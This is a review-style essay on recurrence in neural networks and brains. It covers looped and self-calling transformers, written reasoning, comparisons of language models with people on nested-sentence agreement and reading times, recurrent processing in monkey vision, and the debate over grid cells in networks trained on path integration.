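Extra loops help only if later ones can still read what earlier ones stored. *Rotate the Loop* (Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues, 2026) studies the linear map that some looped models apply between loops. If that map shrinks some directions faster than others, everything the network has stored gradually comes to point the same way. Rotations keep the directions distinct. On lists of 128 permutations, the standard version's accuracy rose from 54% with 16 loops to 77% with 48, although training had used at most 32. The accuracy of the best version with rotations rose from 81% to 93%.

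Looping saves parameters but not computation. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a model with 3.5 billion parameters and 32 loops takes about as much computation as training an ordinary one with 112 billion parameters. The paper's own language models loop only twice. The benefit also depends on the task. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison between a 12-layer block run twice and 24 separate layers. The looped model scored higher on math word problems, 34.3 against 29.3, but was worse at predicting text.

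The second method feeds the hidden state from the top of the network back in at the bottom, without turning it into a token. All layers can then use the result at the next step, which would solve the problem in the bank example. A hidden state can also carry much more information than a single token. But training is slow, as it is with ordinary recurrent networks.

Written steps also send information from the top of the network to the bottom, but through text. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained small transformers on the 60-arrangement game and had them write down the result after every permutation. These networks solved every list, up to the maximum of 128 permutations. When the team replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Networks trained without written steps could follow about 8 permutations with two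 layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

Networks that wrote down only some of the results did no better than chance. When the gaps between written results were short, limited depth cannot explain the failure, because four layers can combine about 30 permutations in one pass. Training must have failed to find a solution that exists.

Writing out intermediate steps also makes learning easier. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained transformers to compute sums of up to 20 numbers modulo 5. The transformers needed about 1,700 examples when they wrote out the running totals after reading all the numbers, but about 2 million when they had to give each total while reading, which prevented them from building on their earlier answers.

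When steps can be combined in pairs, looping takes far fewer steps than writing. A list of 1,000 swaps needs about 10 loops, but 1,000 written results if the model records each one. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer stays within TC0 if the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, while the same number of loops probably takes it beyond TC0. A loop updates every position at once, while a written step adds only one token. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) explains that loops can, in theory, also reproduce written reasoning, one loop per step. Le and colleagues note that this also requires an extra position for every step and wider hidden states.

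### Models that call themselves

Long written reasoning eventually fills a model's context, the text it can attend to at one time. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied models that hand subproblems to fresh copies of themselves. The model writes a subproblem between two special markers. The program that runs the model then pauses the current text and starts the same model on the subproblem alone. When the copy finishes, the program adds the copy's answer to the paused text and deletes the rest of its working.

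Copies can start further copies, so the procedure is recursive and the paused texts form a stack. The program stores the stack, and the network receives only the text on top.

The system's power depends heavily on how deep the calls may go. If each text can hold 1,000 tokens and there are at most three levels, the whole system holds at most 3,000 tokens at a time, not much more than a single text. Yang and colleagues proved that with any fixed maximum depth, such a system is no more powerful than a model that regularly summarizes its reasoning and deletes the original. Without a maximum, the stack can grow far larger than any one text. A model can then carry out a computation whose number of steps is exponential in the size of the text it attends to, because each text only has to record which part of the computation it covers. For example, twenty binary digits are enough to number a million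 steps. A model that kept all its reasoning in one text would need an exponentially longer text.

This saves context but not storage or time. The stack may become exponentially deep, and the model may solve the same subproblem many times unless something stores the answers.

In their clearest experiment, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to evaluate Go positions on a 4×4 board by reproducing an exact solver's search. On searches longer than those in training, the self-calling version reproduced 38.5% without a mistake, compared with 5.6% for a version that could erase and summarize and 1.0% for one that wrote everything in one text. On hard logic puzzles, where guessing gives 50%, a self-calling model scored 64%. Larger language models scored at most 53%, but they had no special training on the puzzles.

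### Whether a model that writes is still feedforward

Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, which the same weights then process. This makes the feedforward network part of a recurrent system whose state is the text. With enough written steps and context, this system can compute anything computable, so the limits on a single pass do not apply to it.

Mozer and colleagues accept that writing out reasoning adds power but consider it a wasteful workaround. They say that people may talk themselves through a calculus problem but do not have to keep reminding themselves how two characters in a book are related. This is a good objection to written reasoning as a model of everyday thought, but it does not show that there is anything such a system cannot do.

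The loop runs only while the model writes. The model reads a long question in a single pass, but attention keeps every token available, so it can go back over the question step by step afterwards. The model may fail to use what it has written. In a guessing game that Mozer and colleagues report, Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 as its secret number in its written reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

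To find out how much reasoning models depend on their written steps, He and colleagues replaced the steps with filler in four older open models and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, though the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning instead lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points. One of those sentences usually states the answer, so the small drop doesn't show whether their order mattered while the model was writing them.

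The experiment measures what these models do without written steps, which may be less than a feedforward network could do. The largest model got 62% right with written reasoning, and at most 3% without it, when combining four rotations described in words. Four steps should fit into one pass, since the two-layer networks in the same study handled about eight. The large model had probably never learned to do the task in one pass.

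The success of reasoning models on long problems shows that a feedforward network is enough as the repeating part of a loop, and that the loop can run through a written record outside the network. This success is therefore not evidence that a single feedforward pass can solve such problems.

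## Nested sentences: language models compared with people

Researchers can use sentences, unlike artificial bracket strings, to compare language models with people who have used the language all their lives. Many of these comparisons test number agreement, the rule that makes "the boys" take "greet" and "the boy" take "greets". The rule depends on sentence structure rather than word order, so in "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb agrees with "boys" even though "car" is closer.

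An experimenter gives the model the sentence up to "car" and compares the probabilities of "greet" and "greets" as the next word. The model is right if it gives the correct form the higher probability, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Both people and models make more mistakes when a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and its verb.

### Two units that carry number

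Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined an LSTM with 1,300 hidden units that had learned English by predicting words in Wikipedia. They switched off one unit at a time and repeated the agreement test. Only two units consistently brought the hardest cases down to about chance:

| Beginning of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
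|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92% | 48% | small change |
| the boy near the cars | 87% | small change | 54% |

Unit 776 stores the subject's grammatical number when it is plural, and unit 988 stores it when it is singular. In both units, the LSTM's write gate opens at the subject and then closes, so the next noun cannot overwrite the stored number. The keep gate stays open until the verb, which preserves the stored number.

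Removing any single unit did little harm when the subject was next to its verb, because the network has a second way to track number. At least ten other units represent the number of the latest noun. They work well in "the boy greets", but in "the boy near the cars" they switch from singular to plural at "cars".

The number units also need a signal that controls when they store information and when they discard it. To find the source of this signal, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the number of open phrases at each word from the network's activity. One of the units the model relied on most, unit 1150, became more active from the subject to the main verb and dropped sharply afterwards, even when two other nouns and verbs came in between. Unit 1150 has unusually strong connections to both number units. While it is active, these connections push the number units' keep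 gates open and their write gates shut.

The evidence that unit 1150 is the controller comes mostly from these connections. Switching off the whole group of units that tracked open phrases impaired agreement across an intervening noun. But unit 1150 was not one of the two units whose loss alone reduced accuracy to chance, so other units probably share this role.

### Why a second subject should get lost

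A memory this small should have trouble with two subjects at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to store "boy" until "knows" and, in the meantime, "farmer" until "watches". If the number units are already storing "boy", they can't also store "farmer". The network should therefore get the outer verb right and the inner one wrong, even though the inner verb is closer to its subject.

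The inner verb should be easier in "the boy that the farmer watches", because the units that track the latest noun can supply the verb's number. Agreement should also cause little trouble when one clause follows the other, as in "the boy says that the farmer near the fathers watches", because the number units are free again after "says".

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this in Italian. They first checked whether the small memory was specific to one network by taking an existing Italian LSTM and training 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. In all 20, removing fewer than four units reduced accuracy on agreement with a plural subject to chance when a singular noun came between the subject and the verb. Removing more brought accuracy down to about 10%, because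 the networks then chose the singular by default. Some networks used one unit for both singular and plural, with negative values for singular and positive values for plural. Grammatical gender also depended on only a few units.

The networks' errors matched the prediction. They made almost no errors when the clauses followed one another. With nested clauses, they did better than chance on the outer verb, and also on the inner verb if its subject was next to it. But when a phrase separated the inner subject from its verb and the two subjects differed in number, they got the inner verb right less than half the time. If they had only forgotten the inner subject, they would have been right about half the time. They usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, which was the number stored in their number units.

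### The same test with people

Lakretz and colleagues next asked whether people make the same mistakes. They had 61 psychology students in Milan, all native Italian speakers, read 540 sentences each over two sessions on different days. A third were acceptable, a third had a verb with the wrong number, and a third were fillers with other violations of grammar or meaning. The words appeared one at a time, two per second, and the participants reported whether they had noticed a violation. Each session began with 40 practice trials, and every trial ended with feedback. The researchers counted it as an error when a participant missed a verb with the wrong number.

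| Test | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| One clause after the other | almost no errors | few errors |
| Nested clauses, subjects differ in number | more errors on the inner verb | more errors on the inner verb |
| Effect of a longer inner clause | many more errors | no reliable increase in this difficulty |
| Inner verb of the longer clause | below chance | slightly above chance |

The second row is the most interesting because it suggests that distance is not the main source of difficulty. The outer subject is always farther from its verb than the inner subject is from its own, yet the outer verb was not harder.

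The last row shows the main difference between the network and people, but it is less clear-cut than it appears. People's accuracy was only just reliably above chance (p = 0.028), and chance performance isn't directly comparable because the tasks differed. The network chose between two verb forms, while people judged whether a sentence contained any violation. About two-thirds of the sentences did, so someone who had lost track of the subjects but tended to answer "incorrect" would have scored above 50%.

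Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the networks and people may differ in how many subjects they can hold over a distance, with the networks failing at two and people at three. That would fit the difficulty people have with double nesting, but this experiment did not include sentences with three such subjects.

They also argue that the networks had enough training. The training text had about 80 million words, while a child hears fewer than 30 million in the first three years. But the students were 23 on average, so at the same rate they could have heard up to 230 million words, in addition to what they had read.

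### What errors reveal that accuracy hides

There are many ways to get a sentence right, so a high score is weak evidence of a model's method and doesn't show that it reads the way people do. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers. On BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark that asks models to choose the better of two sentences, the best transformer equaled or beat people in 7 of 11 categories.

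Wrong answers are more useful because different methods go wrong in different places. Here are three ways of choosing the verb after a noun phrase with a nested clause:

| Beginning of the sentence | Remembers both subjects | Remembers only the first | Uses the latest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| the key that the man near the cabinet | holds | holds | holds |
| the keys that the man near the cabinet | holds | **hold** | holds |
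| the key that the man near the cabinets | holds | holds | **hold** |
| the keys that the man near the cabinets | holds | **hold** | **hold** |

The wrong answers are in bold. All three methods get the first sentence right. The two faulty methods each get half the sentences right, so we can't distinguish them by overall accuracy, but we can by their answers in the second and third rows.

The same pattern of errors in people and language models does not prove that they share a mechanism. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, describe a theory in which readers store the parts of a sentence separately and look them up by content, so similar parts compete. In this theory, a reader who meets a plural verb may retrieve a plural noun from the wrong clause and miss that the verb disagrees with its subject.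 Such a reader would make the same mistakes as the students in Milan, even with more than one place to store a subject.

Some matches between people and networks also mean little because almost any system would show them. Both do worse on longer and more complicated sentences, as would any system with an imperfect memory. A match means more when the errors are unexpected, such as when both make more errors on the verb closer to its subject.

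To find the mechanism behind errors, researchers need to change something inside the system, as they did when they removed single units from the LSTM. Only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used such interventions. The evidence is also narrow, since 58% of the results came from BERT (a 2018 model) and its variants, and most of the work was on English.

### Transformers below chance, and a reply

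A transformer keeps a separate record of every word, so it should have less trouble with two subjects than an LSTM. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English sentences of the same kind. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb when the inner clause was short, as in "the keys that the man holds". When three words were added, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds", all four models fell below chance in one condition.

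That condition is the last row of the table above, where both of the other nouns are plural. Remembering only the first subject and using the latest noun lead to the same mistake there, so either could explain the failure. The models did not fall below chance in the opposite case, "the key that the men near the cabinet", although the LSTM tested alongside them did. All the models also made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones. Two plural distractors combined with a general preference for plural verbs could therefore explain much of the result. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that transformers have a shortcoming in recursive processing, but one combination of nouns is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

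According to Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), the psychologist Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that the comparison with people was unfair because people in these experiments get instructions, while the transformers had received none. Lampinen tested two versions of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla with a short prompt containing example sentences. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Eight examples improved both models considerably.

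Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so model size may explain part of the difference between the two studies. It cannot explain why the same models did better with eight examples than with two.

The objection is strong. Without a prompt, a language model estimates which word is likely to come next in ordinary text, and ordinary text contains agreement mistakes. The students in Milan knew they were looking for violations. They also had 80 practice trials and feedback on 540 more, which is far more help than two example sentences provide.

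None of the three comparisons held everything equal:

| Comparison | What was similar | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Italian LSTMs and Italian students | language, type of sentence | task; only people had practice and feedback |
| GPT-2 and Italian students | type of sentence | language, task; only people had practice and feedback |
| Chinchilla with examples and people | both had some preparation | amount of text read, access to earlier words |

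The best comparison depends on the question. A test of whether a model can handle nested agreement at all should give the model examples. For a comparison of how a model and a person read without preparation, the fairest match for an unprompted model would be people's answers on their first trials.

The last row of the table may explain why the larger models do better than people. Lappin cites Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen's argument that language models have perfect access to a great deal of earlier text, while people's memory of a sentence fades as it gets longer and more complex. If they are right, passing the test shows that a model can find the right noun, but a person who passes must have kept track of that noun with far less memory.

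### Clauses nested up to six deep

Agreement tests require only a choice between two verb forms. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests whether models understand who did what, and how this changes with the depth of nesting. Its benchmark, CenterBench, has 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses and 9,720 questions about them. A typical sentence at a depth of two is "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over".

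Half the sentences describe plausible events. In the other half, the actions belong to the wrong characters, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A reader who follows the grammar should do equally well on both kinds, while one who guesses from general knowledge will say the mailman delivered the mail.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions without writing out any reasoning first. Their accuracy fell from about 80% at a depth of one to between 24% and 52% at a depth of six. Plausibility made little difference up to a depth of two. At greater depths, the models did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, and the average gap grew to more than nine percentage points at a depth of six.

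The gap was widest on easy questions such as "What did the dog do?" and "Who startled the dog?". The table gives Claude's scores on these:

| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% | 98% | 93% |
| 6 | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |

Written reasoning nearly eliminated the gap, which is consistent with the finding that extra serial steps help on artificial tasks. The effect varied by model, and for Gemini and DeepSeek, reasoning helped more on the plausible sentences.

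The models in this experiment are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a poor measure of what language models can do. The widening gap is still useful, because it suggests how a reader may fall back on general knowledge when the grammar becomes too hard to follow. Madhusudan and colleagues also see signs of this in the models' written reasoning. For example, where the grammar required a bicycle to have "orbited", Gemini chose "cycled around" because it made more sense.

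But the design exaggerates the effect. In an implausible sentence, each character's usual action belongs to another character in the same sentence, so relying on general knowledge leads to a specific wrong answer, whereas in a plausible sentence it leads to the right one. A third set of sentences, in which any character could have done anything, would show how much of the gap arises because general knowledge helps with plausible sentences and how much because it misleads in implausible ones. The first two sets also use different words, and strings of verbs such as "pedaled past whistled at taxied" are hard even for a careful reader to divide up.

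The harder questions ask about causes and consequences that the sentences often do not state. "The dog that the mailman startled barked" suggests that the dog barked because of the mailman, but by the same logic, the expected answer for the waiter is that he delivered mail because the mailman had seated him. On plausible sentences with a single nested clause, Claude got 99% of the easy questions right but only 45% of the hard ones. Many of its errors on hard questions may therefore be disagreements with the answer key.

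The headline figure for Claude's plausibility gap is a median of 26.8 points across depths and question types, but Claude's average advantage on plausible sentences, calculated from its published scores, is only about 8 points. The median probably counts differences in either direction.

A pilot study with people was too small to settle how they compare with language models. Twenty-four volunteers each read one sentence, with at most four nested clauses, and answered six questions about it. On plausible sentences, they got 83% right at a depth of one, 67% at two, 39% at three and 72% at four. At a depth of three, they did better on implausible sentences than on plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention to grammar when they can't rely on meaning. However, each of these percentages comes from only 18 answers, given by three people about a single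 sentence, so the sentence at a depth of four may just have been easier than the one at three.

### Reading times

Reading times provide a finer comparison than right and wrong answers, and readers do not need to learn an unusual task. Researchers usually compare them with a model's "surprisal" at each word:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Researchers assume that people take longer to read words that are harder to predict.

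*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) uses surprisal to study agreement attraction, the effect of an unrelated noun on how people process a verb. "The key to the cabinets were rusty" and "The key to the cabinet were rusty" are both ungrammatical, but people read "were" faster in the first sentence, as if "cabinets" had made it partly acceptable. The effect appears reliably only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrong, so a good model should show it only in that case.

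They tested 11 transformers with about 120 million to 4 billion parameters and compared the results with reading times from an earlier experiment. When the distracting noun was in a phrase such as "on the posters", the models matched people well. People show the effect when the subject is singular and the verb is wrong. In that condition, a plural distractor lowered the wrong verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits on average, making the verb about five times as probable. Most of the models also showed a weaker effect with plural subjects and wrong verbs, but the people in the experiment did not.

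The models matched people less closely on nested clauses, such as "the marines who the officer want to promote", and none reproduced the whole human pattern. People showed the same pattern as before. Most of the models still showed the main effect, but they also showed effects that people do not, which varied by model. When the inner subject was plural and the verb correct, 10 of the 11 models predicted the verb more easily after a singular outer subject. A singular outer subject should have made the verb harder to predict, if it had any effect.

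One explanation von der Malsburg and Padó consider is that the models' estimates may have been less reliable for the nested sentences, whose verbs were harder to predict. But larger models should then have done better, and the two Gemma 3 models, among the more recent in the study, were the furthest from people. Another is that people retrieve words from a limited memory, while transformers can attend to the whole sentence. This difference might matter little in simple phrases and more in nested clauses.

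Language models may reproduce the human pattern of agreement errors because the texts they learn from contain many errors of this kind. If so, even a detailed match in errors would be evidence of shared data rather than of a structure that models and people share. Removing these errors from the training text and repeating the test would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The results also give reason not to treat all transformers as alike. A study of one model and one type of phrase could have found an excellent or a poor match with people, depending on which model and phrase type it used.

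### Do people's limits come from experience?

Christiansen and Chater, who deny that people need a special mechanism for recursion, call their view a usage-based account. It traces failures at deep nesting to limits on sequence learning and to a lack of practice. They support it with an error that simple recurrent networks predicted. Consider these two sentences:

- "The chef who the waiter who the busboy offended appreciated admired the musicians."
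- "The chef who the waiter who the busboy offended frequently admired the musicians."

Only the first sentence is grammatical. In the second, "the waiter" has no verb. An earlier study had found that people rated sentences with a missing verb no worse than complete ones. The networks even favored the ungrammatical version. Christiansen and Maryellen MacDonald then asked people to judge such sentences word by word, and the participants also rated the ungrammatical version as better. This match is good evidence because one would hardly expect readers to prefer the ungrammatical sentence.

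Experience also seems to matter. French readers show the effect too, but German and Dutch readers usually do not in their own languages, where verbs often come at the end of a clause and readers get more practice waiting for them. These readers do show the effect when they read English. This supports Christiansen and Chater's objection to a fixed memory limit, since the same person may overlook a missing verb in one language and notice it in another.

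Practice in a language does not remove the limit entirely. In another experiment, German and Dutch speakers learned sequences of nonsense syllables in which "ba" went with "la", "wu" with "tu" and "yo" with "no". After training on nested sequences such as "ba wu yo no tu la", they did not slow down when the fifth syllable, which corresponds to the missing verb, was wrong. With crossed sequences such as "ba wu yo la tu no", they did slow down.

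The usage-based account may also explain why languages contain so little deep nesting. If nested patterns are hard to learn, each generation will tend to pass on easier ones. In one experiment, each person learned one of two artificial languages made of the same words. One language ordered its phrases consistently, while the other mixed two orders and so produced more nesting. People correctly judged 61% of new sentences in the consistent language and 53% in the mixed one, where guessing would give 50%. The difference fits the account, though neither group learned much.

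Memory-based theories can explain part of the same evidence. One that Lakretz and colleagues review calculates the effort of connecting each verb to its nouns by counting the nouns and verbs in between. In "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", the effort is 3 at "bit", 7 at "chased" and 5 at "ran". The middle verb is the hardest, and it is also the one that readers don't notice is missing when it is left out. The theory predicts this without any learning, but by itself it does not explain the differences between languages.

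Like the small recurrent networks, the language model Chinchilla learned from examples without any built-in grammar, yet with a short prompt it outperformed people on nested agreement. Learning from examples therefore does not by itself produce human limits. The small networks resembled people partly because they had to compress the whole sentence into a limited hidden state. This is compatible with the usage-based account, which has always combined experience with limits on learning and memory, but those limits must now explain more of people's difficulty with nested sentences.

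Others doubt that general learning abilities are enough. Koo and Kim (2026), in *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models*, studied sentences in which a reader has to connect "who" to a verb much later on. Earlier experiments had found that people read "pleased" faster in the first of these phrases than in the second:

- the manager who the consultant claimed that the new proposal had pleased
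- the manager who the consultant's claim about the new proposal had pleased

In one linguistic theory, "who" stops at the beginning of the clause "that the new proposal had pleased" on its way to the front of the sentence. This gives the reader an intermediate point from which to connect "who" to the verb. The second phrase has no such stopping place. The words don't show where "who" stops, so a learner would have to infer it.

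Koo and Kim measured the surprisal of "pleased" in GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo and OPT. The word was not easier to predict in the first phrase for any of the models. In a related construction, where the reader has to fill in a missing clause, GPT-2 XL showed the opposite of the human pattern. Koo and Kim take these results as support for the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which holds that people know things about grammar that they could not have learned from what they hear, so some of this knowledge must be innate.

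The argument relies too heavily on three fairly small models. Koo and Kim acknowledge that larger models might behave differently, and the failure of some learners doesn't show that all would fail. Surprisal is also a problematic measure because it reflects only how predictable the verb is, whereas people may read "pleased" faster because they can retrieve "who" from memory more easily. A model that represented the stopping place perfectly might show no change in surprisal. The experiment also used only 24 sets of sentences. For GPT-Neo, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the margin of error extended more than one bit in either direction, enough to cover a doubling of the verb's probability.

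## Vision, navigation and memory for sequences

Researchers also compare networks with brains on abilities unrelated to grammar. Monkeys, rats and mice share many of these abilities, so researchers can record from their neurons and compare both the animals' neural activity and their answers with the network's.

### Recognizing objects at a glance

People and monkeys can identify an object in a picture within about 200 milliseconds, which suggests that one pass from the eye through the visual areas may be enough. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, several kinds of evidence support this view for ordinary pictures, but harder ones, such as pictures of partly hidden objects, probably need more than one pass. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* notes that in the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that recognizes objects, every feedforward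 connection has at least one non-feedforward connection running parallel to it. These extra connections may mainly serve something slower, such as learning, so their presence doesn't show that recognition needs more than one pass.

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for images on which the loops might matter. They showed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object to 88 people, two monkeys and AlexNet, a feedforward network with eight layers. The people and monkeys saw each image for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects. AlexNet did far worse than the primates on 266 "challenge" images and about as well as they did on 149 "control" images. The researchers could not see any property that distinguished the two sets of images.

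If the challenge images need extra rounds of processing, the object's identity should show up later in brain activity. The team recorded activity at 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the ventral stream. For every 10-millisecond window, they trained a linear classifier to identify the object from this activity, and noted when the classifier became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 milliseconds after the image appeared for control images and 145 milliseconds for challenge images.

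The neurons began responding to both groups at almost exactly the same time, so a slow start does not explain the delay. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds when the team equalized contrast and similar properties, and about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys viewed the images without a task. By one estimate, each stage of the ventral stream takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, so 30 milliseconds would allow two or three more stages of processing.

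In another experiment, a scrambled picture, called a mask, immediately followed each image. The mask probably disrupts feedback more than the first pass through the visual areas. When the images lasted 167 milliseconds or less, the mask impaired performance more on challenge images than on control images. At 267 milliseconds, this difference disappeared. This fits the idea that challenge images need loops, although a mask could also interrupt a slow feedforward response.

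The team then tested how well activity in different networks predicted the neurons' activity. AlexNet accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in the early responses but less than 20% in the late ones. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better, as did CORnet, a recurrent network with only four layers whose loops run for five steps. CORnet's first steps matched the early responses best, and its later steps matched the late ones. The very deep networks also recognized some of the challenge images. The images they still missed took the monkeys' brains even longer to recognize.

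Training these models can produce a solution with loops (learnability) or one with extra layers instead. Loops are therefore not necessary for the task in general, as expected, because a loop that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into layers. The case for loops is stronger in the monkey, which has only a few visual areas and cannot add more for a difficult picture. Reusing those areas is the obvious way to get more processing. Still, "critical", the team's word for the role of loops in recognition, is a strong word for this evidence, because the team did not switch off the loops and slower feedforward routes might also produce late answers.

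The results suggest that some pictures need loops even though they aren't obviously difficult. Whether something hid part of the object predicted the delay only weakly. The gap between AlexNet's performance and the monkeys' predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.44.

*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combines electrical recordings from 31 people with brain scans of 27. Loops changed activity in the early visual areas first and in an object-selective area later. In the object-selective area, they shifted activity from features of medium complexity to more complex ones, which suggests that loops do more than amplify the first response.

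### Adding up one's own movements

Path integration means working out one's position by adding up one's own movements. Someone who walks ten steps east, four north and three west in the dark is now seven steps east and four north of the start. They can forget the route as long as they keep the two totals:

new position = old position + latest movement

This is the counter from earlier sections in two dimensions, and a recurrent network can carry the totals in its hidden state.

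In mammals, grid cells in the entorhinal cortex seem to do this job. The entorhinal cortex is connected to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. As the animal moves, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Grid cells belong to groups called modules. Cells in the same module have the same pattern, shifted by different amounts, while the spacing differs between modules. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires at one or a few places.

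Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain why this arrangement suits path integration. Consider a corridor with 15 positions. With one place cell per position, a step to the right simply activates the next cell, but this takes 15 cells. Two modules that repeat every three and every five positions need only eight:

| Position | Active cell in the module of three | Active cell in the module of five |
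|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Every position has its own combination of active cells. A step to the right moves the activity in each module to the next cell, without information from the other module. If each cell fired at scattered places instead, the combinations could still identify every position, but the brain would have to learn separately which combination follows which.

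Animal experiments support the link. When researchers removed a type of receptor in and around this region of the mouse brain, grid cells lost their pattern while other spatial cells kept theirs, and the mice got worse at path integration.

In 2018, two teams reported that recurrent networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units without anyone designing them. Neither team's units matched real grid cells well. One team's grids were often square. The other team's looked more realistic but were no more regular than smoothed random noise, according to *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023).

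Sorscher and colleagues trained a simpler recurrent network. It received the velocity of a simulated animal in a square arena and had to report the animal's position as the activity of simulated place cells. Real firing rates cannot be negative, and when the team imposed the same limit on the network's units, many of them developed regular hexagonal grids. When the team also kept the connections weak, the network continued to track position beyond the walls of the arena it had trained in. They concluded that hexagonal grids arise naturally in networks that learn path integration under simple biological constraints.

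### How much the modelers built in

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) objected in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that the grids came from the modelers' choices rather than from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks of many designs. Most learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimeters in an arena 2.2 meters wide, but few had even one unit that passed a lenient test for a grid.

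Whether grids appeared depended on the format in which a network had to report position. Grids did not appear when networks reported coordinates, or when each simulated place cell had a simple bell-shaped field. They appeared when each place cell was active at the center of its field and suppressed in a ring around it, and only with particular proportions. Real place cells have no such ring. The ring matters because it builds a preferred distance into the targets, and the network's units then reproduce that distance. The modelers therefore set the grid spacing when they chose the width of the place fields, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain.

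The networks also produced only one module, while animals have several. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the simulated place cells more realistic, with fields of different sizes and several fields per cell, the networks tracked position as well as before but the grids disappeared. Sorscher and colleagues' own work also supports the objection, because they found the same hexagonal grids in a feedforward network that received place-cell activity as input and did no path integration.

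Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already explained when grids fail to appear, that the result did not depend on an exact field width, and that even bell-shaped fields could produce regular patterns with the right settings. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues checked these claims in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). Sorscher and colleagues had tested widths from 11 to 13 centimeters, but across a range of 8 to 20 centimeters, grids appeared at some widths and not at others. Their new code for bell-shaped fields used a more complicated network that randomly switched off half the units in one layer during training. It produced square patterns, which vanished when the critics switched off fewer units or changed the learning rate, although the network still tracked position well. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for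 the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), by mostly the same critics, concludes that the grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

In their review, Dorrell and Whittington accept much of this criticism. They consider the unrealistic place cells a serious problem, but they do not think the need for exact settings is fatal, because the brain could use those settings. They also argue that path integration matters after all. Models that only have to encode position can produce hexagonal grids, but the grids fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other. When the models also have to integrate movements, the grids line up, as they do within a module in the brain.

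The two researchers then calculated which code is best when neurons are scarce. The answer depends on whether the model must integrate movements and on how one measures the quality of a code:

| Measure of quality | Only encodes position | Also integrates movements |
|---|---|---|
| rewards separating positions even further once they are easy to tell apart | place cells with one field | one module of grid cells |
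| stops rewarding this once positions are easy to tell apart | place cells with several scattered fields | several modules of grid cells |

With plenty of neurons, place cells are best in all four cases. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models, their own and one from Schaeffer's group, in which several modules emerge as the best solution without anyone building them in. The two sides therefore now agree on more than the rebuttals suggest. Path integration alone does not produce grid cells, but it seems to be an essential part of the explanation.

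A grid-like unit in a network may also have a different role from a grid cell in a brain. Standard recurrent networks integrate movements mainly through units that fire in parallel bands, each tracking movement along one direction. They can do this without their grid-like units, whereas the mice with disrupted grid cells got worse at it.

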